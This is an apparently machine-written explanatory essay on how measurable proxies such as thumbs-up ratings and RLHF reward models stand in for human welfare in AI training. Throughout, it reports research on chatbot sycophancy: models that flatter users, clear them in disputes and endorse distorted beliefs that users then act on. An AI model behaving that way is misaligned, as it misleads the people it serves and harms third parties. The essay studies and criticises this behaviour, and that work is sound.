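# Proxies for human welfare in AI training: how they are chosen and tested, and how they fail

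## What a welfare proxy is and where AI training uses one

A welfare proxy is a measurable quantity used in training or judging an AI system to stand in for how well people's lives go. Developers of chatbots, social feeds and recommendation systems often want their products to leave people better off, but they cannot measure this directly. Instead, they train and test on what they can record, such as clicks, hours of viewing, thumbs-up ratings on answers and survey replies. How far to trust these proxies is partly a philosophical question, since it depends on what welfare is, and partly an empirical one.

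*Welfare*, or well-being, means how well a person's life is going for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral value. A gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it is also good for the giver is a separate question. A *target outcome* is what a developer wants a system to improve, such as a user's welfare three months after a conversation. A *proxy* is the measurable quantity the developer uses in its place. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from software that helps professionals make decisions. A hospital cares about medical need, but its model predicts the cost of care. An employer cares about job performance, but its model predicts supervisors' reviews. The databases contain only the costs and the reviews. The paper reports that institutions overlooked this kind of difference, and that the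 resulting harms included unwarranted firings of teachers and unequal access to medical resources. A *satisfaction signal* is a proxy that records that a user liked something, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers.

In a hypothetical case, a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister and asks whether she was in the wrong. The chatbot says she was right, and she gives the response a thumbs-up. The developer has a record of the thumbs-up but doesn't know that the sisters are not speaking three months later.

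People do use chatbots like this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found groups of users who repeatedly asked for verdicts on their relationships, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "did I handle it correctly". Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The closest experiment to the sisters' case is in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). They had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own, over eight rounds, with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed one version to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who got the first version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, and were about 25% surer that they had been right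 and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Because both versions were slanted, the comparison does not show how flattery differs from a balanced answer. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the chat, so we don't know whether any of the conflicts ended differently.

### Why nobody can read welfare off directly

Welfare is difficult to measure partly because nobody can observe it directly. Social scientists have the same problem with socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes their usual solution, a measurement model, which is a statistical model that links an unobservable construct to observable data. A researcher might assume that a person's welfare influences her survey answers and how often she sees friends, and then estimate her welfare from those. The accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption. Even a developer who learned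 that the sisters had stopped speaking would have only one more piece of evidence, and would still have to decide what it implied about welfare.

Effects on welfare also take time to appear. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) focus on effects that appear over days, weeks or longer, such as less regret or a better relationship, whereas training needs a score for each of a great many answers. They call the result a credit-assignment problem. As the gap between an answer and its consequences grows, the feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. In three months the user has talked to friends, to her mother and quite possibly to the chatbot again, so it is hard to tell which conversation to blame for a bad outcome.

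Another problem is that an answer's effect on a user can't be observed directly. The effect is the difference between her welfare after that answer and what it would have been after a different one, and only the first ever occurs. The sisters might have fallen out anyway. Guerdan and colleagues point out that data on decisions generally contain the outcome of the action someone took but not the outcome of the alternative. A randomised experiment can estimate the average effect across many users, but not the effect on any one of them. Without an experiment, even the average is harder to estimate, because users meet a chatbot alongside many other influences on their lives, as Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*.

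Philosophers also disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants or in a list of goods such as friendship, and Denton and colleagues add that standards of well-being differ between cultures. If the user feels calmer without her sister, her life has improved on one view, but on another she has lost something of value regardless of how she feels. A developer could address the delay with patience and money, and the missing comparison with experiments, but more data won't settle the disagreement about what welfare is.

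### From a life to a reward

Several steps therefore separate the target outcome from the scores used to train a chatbot, and information can be lost at each one. The user's life goes better or worse, she forms a judgement of it, and she reports or does something. The product logs part of this. Developers then use the logs to fit a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and train the chatbot on its scores.

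She presses the button before the three months have passed, so she can judge only the answer. The answer may also have altered her judgement. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. Sharma and colleagues found around fifty cases where users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and had apparently acted on them. Most of these users went on believing and expressed no regret. Asking users will not uncover this kind of harm, because part of the harm is that they don't notice it.

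Most judgements also go unreported. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. Of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, about 200 (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The few users who rate are unlikely to be typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave feedback, which can badly distort the results. Suppose 800 of 1,000 conversations went well, and 1% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 4% of dissatisfied users. The log then contains eight thumbs-ups and eight thumbs-downs, so the product seems to fail half the time even though 80% of conversations went well. Statisticians can reweight such data, but at best they recover what all users would have clicked, which is still a measure of satisfaction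 rather than welfare.

Logs record even less. A thumbs-up is a single bit about a single answer, and it doesn't show whether the user found the answer true, kind or merely quick. Nam and colleagues tried to recover more by having a language model grade the tone of each developer's next message. This produced a usable signal on about 8% of turns, and the grades matched human labels three times in four. But the grades still record only mood and, as they concede, a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible and subtly wrong. Logs also miss most of what happens after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages that Claude drafted and then expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me", but their method could detect this only if the user returned to the same conversation to say so.

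The remaining steps are part of the training method, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit the reward model to these choices, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people picked. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and on the standard scale a one-point lead means about 73%. The chatbot then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of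 a wider family of methods, some of which skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Developers now also train on synthetic data that they generate from written principles, although according to Sharma and colleagues human feedback still plays a central part.

A reward model learns from a limited set of ratings but has to score answers nobody has rated, and it will pick up any feature that tends to accompany approval. If accurate answers and agreeable answers both earned thumbs-ups, you can't tell from a high score which kind an answer is. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a set of artificial prompts, it still sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to distort the user's beliefs or take over her decisions.

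Training then turns scoring errors into habits. One user's overly generous thumbs-up affects a single record, but a chatbot that has adapted to many such ratings will tell many people they were right, whether or not they were. The standard warning is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It goes back to a paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, published in the volumes from a Reserve Bank of Australia conference held in Sydney in July 1975. His own version, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The law doesn't specify how much pressure is too much, which a developer would need to know.

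Satisfaction signals can be useful. Anderson and colleagues, who want developers to offer a mode that aims at long-term well-being, accept that training on preferences works well when people can judge success at once, such as by seeing whether code runs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, and it suggests these signals are better at catching failures than at confirming benefits. Denton and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption developers seldom state, that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will do them good over time. This assumption is reasonable when a user wants a spreadsheet formula, but much less so when they want help with a family quarrel.

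### Training, launching and publishing

A proxy can serve as a training reward, a test for launching a new version, or a published evaluation. The training reward usually combines several signals. In its account of how it updates ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI says it combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, among others. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, so developers have to choose how much each proxy counts as well as which proxies to use.

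Before a launch, OpenAI gives the candidate version to a small number of users in an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns people to one of two versions and compares the results. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Using a proxy to choose among finished versions is a weaker form of optimisation than training on it, but a company that tries many candidates and keeps the ones users like best is still optimising for what users like. Problems are more likely when a company uses the same proxy for both training and selection, as OpenAI did with thumbs data for the GPT-4o update it withdrew within days in April 2025, because a launch test that relies on the same ratings as the training reward is poorly suited to catching errors in those ratings.

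A proxy may guide a company's staff as well as its software. The Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs how Facebook changed its News Feed from late 2017. Research had linked active contact with friends to well-being, so managers made "meaningful social interactions" the product teams' goal. Panels of users reported which interactions they had found meaningful, a model learned to predict those reports, and the ranking code gave weight to the predictions. The evidence linking meaningful interactions to well-being came from earlier research on other data, and Facebook published no evaluation of whether its users ended up better off.

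Published evaluations, which are meant to let outsiders check such things, also rely on proxies. Cheng and colleagues scored eleven language models by how often they endorsed what a user had done. One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged the poster at fault in all 2,000, but the models on average cleared the poster in 51% of them. This is useful evidence about *sycophancy*, the habit of giving users agreement or praise they have not earned. But the test uses the readers' verdict as a proxy for the truth about the dispute, and the model's verdict as a proxy for its effect on a person. Anderson and colleagues also criticize tests that cover only a single session, because regret and over-reliance build up across many conversations, and a model can do well on every such test while that happens.

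## Deciding whose welfare counts, in what sense and over how long

Before a developer picks a signal for welfare, somebody has to decide what welfare consists of, whose welfare matters and over what period. If a team skips this step, the signal it picks will still imply answers to these questions. A thumbs-up, for example, counts only one person's approval at the end of one response. Skipping the step seems to be common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of them do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

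### A historical case from health care

The best-documented example of a mistake at this step comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The data are from 2013 to 2015, but the case is still worth studying in detail because outsiders seldom get to see a system's inputs, predictions and eventual outcomes together.

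The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors, among other reasons. Selecting patients by predicted cost therefore favoured White patients over sicker Black patients,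 even though the predictions were accurate. The researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better forecast of cost would not have helped. The researchers trained three new predictors in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. Each predictor also did reasonably well on the other two outcomes, so ordinary accuracy checks would have done little to reveal how much the choice of outcome mattered. The manufacturer then found the same bias among 3.7 million of its own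 patients. Replacing cost with an index of cost and health reduced the bias by 84%.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call this kind of bias distinct from others and harder to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a software tool that picked out the least biased of these three outcomes using a sample of about a thousand patients. But such a tool can only choose among outcomes already recorded. Even the count of chronic conditions was a proxy for how much the programme would help each patient, since the hospitals assumed that the sickest would benefit most.

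### Three accounts of welfare

Welfare in general is harder to measure than illness because philosophers disagree about what to count. They are asking what is good for someone in itself, unlike wealth, which is good only for what it brings. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows the usual division into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit.

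Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. For Jeremy Bentham, the value of a pleasure depended on how intense it was and how long it lasted. On this view, a chatbot's answer to the user who quarrelled with her sister succeeds if she feels better in total over time than she would have felt after a different answer. Whether the sisters are speaking, and whether the chatbot's account of the quarrel was true, matter only insofar as they affect how people feel.

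Many people cannot accept that last part. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were plugged in. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. A chatbot that leaves someone pleasantly but wrongly convinced that she behaved well does something similar on a smaller scale. Hedonists can reply that we would have this intuition even if hedonism were true, because believing that things other than pleasure matter in themselves brings us more pleasure. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to miss it, while those who value novels and friendships for their own sake enjoy them more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being, the source of most of the thought experiments here, rates this as the hedonist's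 best reply and treats the dispute as open.

Desire theories avoid the problem of the experience machine, since someone who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating one. They became dominant partly because economists, who could observe choices but found pleasure hard to measure, began to treat well-being as the satisfaction of the preferences that choices reveal. Machine learning adopted much of this approach. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of *c*). When β is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. The model allows only for random mistakes, so if people reliably choose flattery over advice that would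 serve them better, a system fitted this way will assign flattery a high utility.

The simplest desire theory counts whatever a person wants now. By that standard, a chatbot succeeds when it tells a user she is right, if that is what she wants to hear. The standard counterexample is a boy who has been forbidden to go to a nightclub, holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to spite his mother. Defenders therefore count desires across a whole life, but adding them up also causes problems. Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy because the supply is free and endless. Taking it would produce thousands of satisfied desires and apparently no benefit. A product that creates a habit and then feeds it raises the same difficulty. Defenders can give priority to desires about the shape of one's life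 as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict, but this does not resolve the case of a monk, raised in a monastery, who chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside.

The monk's case leads to the informed-desire version, on which the best life for someone is the one she would want if she knew all the facts except facts about value. John Rawls's example of a fully informed mathematician who wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns is meant as a counterexample. Defenders of the view can answer that if she is fully informed and not neurotic, counting grass is the best life for her. A deeper objection, from Aristotle, is that we want things because we think them good, so wanting them cannot be what makes them good.

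On this view, success for the user might mean getting what she would want if she knew how her sister saw the quarrel and what years of silence would be like. But a strict desire theorist counts only desires a person actually has, so if she would want a reconciliation with full information but does not want one now, engineering one does her no good. That seems to favour giving her the facts over steering her towards an outcome.

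Objective-list theorists name goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. By this standard, repairing the friendship counts as success, and so does understanding the quarrel accurately, even if reaching that understanding was unpleasant. Whether she owed her sister an apology is a separate, moral question. The usual objection is that this view is élitist, because it allows a developer to tell a woman who is content without her sister that she is worse off. Some theorists respond with a hybrid, in which friendship benefits her only if she also enjoys it or wants it. Others add autonomy to the list, so that running her own life also counts as a good, or reply that an élitist theory can still be true.

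For most products, developers probably do not need to decide which theory of welfare is right. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by AI researchers in The Gradient, reports a failed attempt to settle the question and concludes that settling it is unnecessary, since there is wide agreement that close relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and positive emotions make lives go better. But the theories disagree about a user who is happily estranged from her sister because of a false story, and a flattering chatbot could produce such a case. The essay also takes a side by grounding human benefit in lived experience, a view that someone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine has reason to reject.

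### People who expect little

A further difficulty for both pleasure and desire is that people adjust their hopes to what they can get. Someone who has been poor or badly treated all her life may report being content and want nothing more, because wanting more has only ever brought disappointment. Philosophers call these *adaptive preferences*, and the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the problem central to their work. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the problem arises whether we identify well-being with happiness or with satisfied desires. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concludes that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy.

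Suppose the user has never had a friendship that lasted. She may lose her sister, feel no great regret and give the chatbot five stars. More information might not change this, because she may already know the facts but have low expectations. Sen proposed looking instead at what people are really able to do and be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives being in good health and having loving relationships as examples. For the quarrel, this would mean finding out whether she could make up with her sister if she chose to, and whether she has anyone else to turn to.

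Critics object that calling a preference adaptive is a convenient way to ignore it, and that the people ignored are often those who already have the least say. The objection has force against a developer who overrules users, but less against one who only measures what options users have, because measuring does not require telling them which to take.

Chatbots also complicate matters because people adapt to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can adapt to an addictive environment as well as an oppressive one. A user who gets used to constant agreement might find ordinary friends harsh, and her ratings would then favour the chatbot because of a change in her preferences that it had helped to cause.

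### One concept of welfare or several

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova doubts that researchers need a single theory of well-being for everyone. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), she argues for more modest theories, each covering a kind of person in a kind of situation, such as young children or people caring for a sick relative. What we mean by doing well also depends on the context. If a stranger helps you up after a fall and asks if you are all right, they want to know if you are hurt, but an old friend who asks the same thing over dinner may want to know about your marriage. Most philosophers assume that one account fits everybody, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but some would have one theory for adults and another for children.

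If Alexandrova is right, a company should use separate welfare scores for a coding assistant, a homework tutor and a companion app. The tutor's score might measure what a child can do unaided next term, and the companion's might measure whether a lonely adult has people to call. But scores for different products would not be comparable, and a company could choose whichever concept of welfare makes its product look best. Writing down the concept before collecting results would limit that.

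### How long to wait

A short horizon and a long one can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. In an invented example, a flattering answer about a quarrel raises the user's well-being by 2 points in the first week, then lowers it by a quarter of a point in every later week as the quarrel gets worse. A candid answer lowers it by 1 point in the first week, then raises it by a quarter of a point in every later week. After four weeks the flattering answer is ahead, by 1.25 points to −0.25. The two are level at seven weeks, and after thirteen the candid answer leads by 2 points to −1. Even a careful one-month study would therefore show the flattering answer ahead, although the candid one is better over three months.

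Anderson and colleagues give a more realistic example in which someone keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals and keeps hearing that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is bad, but over several weeks the replies can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation. Anderson and colleagues also cite evidence that people get used to improvements in their lives, so an early gain may fade even if nothing has gone wrong.

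Waiting longer to measure welfare is not always better, because delay adds noise. It makes sense to wait until the consequences in question have had time to appear. For a recipe, that is dinner time, and for advice about leaving a job, it may be a year or more. Adding up welfare across weeks is also contestable. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total welfare.

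A longer horizon also raises the problem of whether to use the user's earlier or later judgement when she has changed. After three months of conversations, she may sincerely believe that she is well rid of her sister, though the idea would have appalled her at the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider serving a person's current preferences, which gives a system room to shift them, and combining her earlier and later preferences, which requires weights that nobody knows how to set. When someone changes her mind because she is better informed, there is a good case for using the later view, but a change that comes from drift or pressure gives no similar reason to choose either one. At a minimum, a developer can record what users hoped for before they started, so that later changes are visible.

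### The user and everyone else

The sister has a stake in the chatbot's answer but never gets to rate it, and neither do most of the other people whom users ask about, including partners, colleagues and children. Cheng and colleagues found that flattered participants were less willing to make amends, so some of the likely harm fell on people outside the experiment. Anderson and colleagues observe that companies optimise their commercial systems almost entirely for measures of the individual user, and check for effects on others afterwards, if at all.

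Economists have a formal way to include other people. John Harsanyi proved that if everyone's preferences, and those of the decision-maker, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, if everyone shares the same beliefs, and if the decision-maker always prefers what everyone prefers, then the decision-maker must be maximising a weighted sum of individual utilities. For the two sisters, that is

U = w₁ × U(user) + w₂ × U(sister).

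Training on the user's thumbs-up in effect sets w₂ to zero, except insofar as she considers her sister's interests when she rates. The theorem does not fix the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, on the grounds that someone who did not know which of the people they would be would weigh everyone alike.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one person's utility can always be compared with another's, and they warn that weighting everyone equally can work badly in practice. If most data labelers do not notice a demeaning remark about a minority, averaging the labels will teach a system that the remark is harmless. They suggest giving more weight to those whom the harm would affect most. Anderson and colleagues would instead add constraints for harms to others. With weights, a large enough benefit to the user can justify any harm to someone else, whereas a constraint rules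 out some harms however much the user gains.

### A person's good and her right to choose

Even if a developer is confident, and correct, that a user would benefit from making up with her sister, that alone does not justify the chatbot in pushing her to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications. Someone can hold a demanding view of the good life and still believe that no one may interfere with people who ignore it. Pushing can also backfire, because heavy-handed guidance tends to provoke resistance.

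*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing. It responds to the charge of paternalism by proposing that users choose what the system aims at. One user may want a chatbot that simply follows instructions, while another may authorise it to hold her to her longer-term goals, for instance through an opt-in mode. The paper distinguishes guidance that users have consented to from "technocratic imposition", in which the developer decides what the system aims at.

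Consent seems the right place to start, but adaptive preferences weaken it. People who expect little from their relationships will probably ask for little help with them. A user's general agreement to be challenged also doesn't settle how hard the chatbot should press her on an evening when she is upset and wants comfort.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that general-purpose assistants should not be built to maximise preferences, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons, which makes preferences only evidence about what matters. Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone choosing between two careers may find neither better without thinking them equal. Most RLHF data record raters' judgements of whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it follows instructions or avoids harm, rather than preferences about the raters' own lives.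 In effect, developers already train systems to meet standards, but describe the result as alignment with human preferences.

The alternative is to choose the standards openly, based on the system's social role, and let the people affected negotiate them. On this view, a good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what someone wants. It helps with hard choices without claiming to know the best option, respects values that may conflict with the immediate request, and takes other people's interests seriously. With the quarrelling sisters, it might point out that it has heard only one side, ask what the user wants from the relationship, and leave the decision to her.

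A reviewer can check all of this the same day instead of waiting three months, which is a considerable practical advantage. But an assistant can fully meet a role standard without doing its users any good, just as a doctor can follow every guideline and the patient can still get worse. For a developer whose aim is welfare, compliance with the standard is therefore another proxy that needs testing against the outcome.

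There is a reasonable case for staying with preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel or doing maths homework, where people can readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Defenders can extend the approach by using informed preferences or by including what people want for others, and they can use Harsanyi's theorem as a principled way to combine different people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard both extensions as partial solutions that fail when someone's values have changed, and they reject the theorem's assumptions. Anderson and colleagues take seriously the practical argument that systems trained on preferences are pleasant to use and do not moralise, and they would leave preference training as the default.

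Preferences also have the advantage of coming from users, whereas the developer will write the role standard unless outsiders get a say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people with different values can more easily agree on rules of conduct than on a ranking of every possible outcome. This is plausible for a rule against declaring who was right in a dispute after hearing only one side. People will find it harder to agree on how far an assistant should press a point that a user does not want to hear.

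## Judging moral outcomes without an agreed right answer

Some developers want a chatbot to help people behave well as well as leave them better off. To measure this, they have to separate whether the chatbot's answer is morally right, whether people approve of it, and whether the user acts better afterwards. Suppose the chatbot tells a user that she was right to stop speaking to her sister. The chatbot can be wrong even if she and a thousand strangers agree with it. And if it is wrong, she may still call her sister the next day because she misses her, and so behave well after bad advice.

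Conduct seems the most objective of these, since someone could at least record whether she called her sister. But a developer who counts the call as an improvement assumes she should have made it. If her sister had been stealing from her, staying away might have been better. Using conduct as a measure therefore still requires a moral standard. Researchers have looked for one in crowd votes, expert opinion, written principles, the quality of an answer's reasoning and people's own considered views.

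### Whether a moral label can be wrong

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Their best argument is that we seem able to make moral mistakes. Many people in slave-owning societies approved of slavery, and it is hard to believe that they merely had different tastes from ours. If realism is true, a label can be false even when every rater agrees on it, just as everyone can be wrong about the age of the Earth.

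The best-known case against realism comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are objective values. *Limitations of Computational Morality* brings his view into the debate about AI moral advisers. Mackie argued that differences between societies' moral codes are easier to explain by how people live than by how well they perceive moral facts. He also thought that objective values would be very strange, because they would have to give everyone a reason to act regardless of what they wanted. Realists reply that scientists disagree too, and that the rules of logic also seem to bind people whatever they want.

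Even if Mackie is right, a label can be wrong for ordinary reasons. The voters may have heard only one side of the story, or may not be typical of the community whose opinion the label is meant to represent. They may have judged one person by a rule they would not apply to another, or given a verdict they would take back after more thought. A developer can check for all of these problems without settling the philosophical dispute. The dispute matters more when most informed, representative and thoughtful people agree but a few dissent. A realist has to allow that the dissenters may be correct, which is a reason to keep their verdicts in the data.

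### Votes from a crowd

A popular source of moral labels is r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum whose verdicts served as the baseline in the sycophancy test described earlier. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) defines five verdicts that commenters can give. They can blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say they need more information. The forum offers hundreds of thousands of real, ordinary disputes, and the verdicts are free. But a vote measures only what people on one forum think of a story told by one of the parties.

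*Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2026) examined 126,716 comments from users whose earlier posts indicated their gender and age. Women wrote about four in five of the comments. Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, and 5.4 points more likely when the other party was of the other gender. These correlations are fairly small, but collecting more votes from the same people will not remove them. The researchers also had to simplify the verdicts, so they counted "both at fault" as blaming the poster and "neither at fault" as clearing the poster, and dropped requests for more information. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a chatbot trained on such labels could not learn when to ask for the other side of the story.

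Training on votes can also hide disagreement. Suppose 70 of 100 voters clear a poster, and a developer rewards the chatbot whenever its verdict matches that of a voter picked at random. A chatbot that always clears the poster earns the reward 70% of the time, while one that matches the split by clearing the poster in 70% of its replies earns it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training therefore favours giving the majority verdict every time, and users never learn that 30% of voters disagreed.

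The size of the disagreement affects what people conclude. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas from the forum, then judged them again. Before the second judgement, some of them saw what share of the forum's users had disagreed with them, without any arguments. Among these people, 15.9% of judgements weakened, meaning the person changed the verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Other people grew more confident. The experiment doesn't show that the second judgements were better.

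Defenders of crowd labels can say that the labels describe moral opinion without prescribing anything, as the makers of Delphi, a 2021 model trained on crowd judgements, said of their system. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that a model that issues moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. This seems right for a chatbot, since someone who asks whether she was in the wrong will take the reply as an answer, even if the chatbot's makers call it a description. A model's description of moral opinion may also be inaccurate. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two older OpenAI models' predictions of 940 people's ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with the actual ratings but were clearly off in 52 of the 60. Both results are possible because predictions can rise and fall with the ratings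 while still being too high or too low.

### Expert opinion

Experts in ethics should notice considerations that other people miss, and they can give reasons that others can check. But an expert label measures the judgement of whichever experts the developer chose. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early system, MedEthEx, that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist scored each option on four duties, including respect for autonomy and avoiding harm, and said which option was right. MedEthEx searched for a rule that fitted all her verdicts. Ethicists disagree about both principles and cases, but MedEthEx needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

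A newer line of research compares AI advice with an expert's. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4 answer the same dilemmas, with one of Appiah's replies as a style guide. None of the 187 participants, who were online volunteers, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy, knew who had written which answer. Those who rated the usefulness of one answer at a time on a seven-point scale gave GPT-4 and Appiah similar scores. Those who saw both answers chose GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, too few to distinguish the result from an even split.

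The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 642 people in three groups. The first group saw only the dilemma and said they would rather consult an AI than a human expert in 27% of cases. The second group read both pieces of advice with the sources marked and found the AI's more useful in 47% of cases. The third group read the advice with the sources hidden and preferred the AI's in 54% of cases. The rise from 27% to 47% is partly because the first group was asked whom they would consult, while the second was asked whose advice was more useful. The difference between 47% and 54% is easier to interpret because both groups read the same advice and only the labelling changed.

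These results measure approval. Participants imagined themselves in a stranger's position, and the researchers did not follow anyone who acted on the advice. Matching Appiah's advice for usefulness also does not make GPT-4's advice correct, since Appiah can be wrong. Approval can also depend on writing style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of undergraduates. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes this to style. Style is less of a concern for Meincke and colleagues' result because they used a sample reply.

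### Agreement with written principles

A developer can also write down principles and score answers by how well they comply, as Anthropic does with its constitution for Claude. The main advantage is openness. Outsiders can read a principle and object to it, which they can't do with the preferences buried in a million ratings. Scoring is also cheap, because a language model can do it.

Checking a model's answers against a set of principles measures compliance, but principles conflict. Honesty and kindness lead to different answers to someone who has treated her sister badly. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning disagreements like this into a score or an ordered list. Compression makes training possible, but whoever ranked the principles has already decided many of the hard cases. Two companies that ranked them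 differently could each report excellent compliance while their chatbots gave opposite advice.

### Scoring the reasoning

If thoughtful people can defend opposite verdicts, it may be fairer to mark the reasoning than the verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt described here. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might be that the answer mentions a particular person's interests. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (very damaging) to +3 (essential), and a language model checks each answer against the list.

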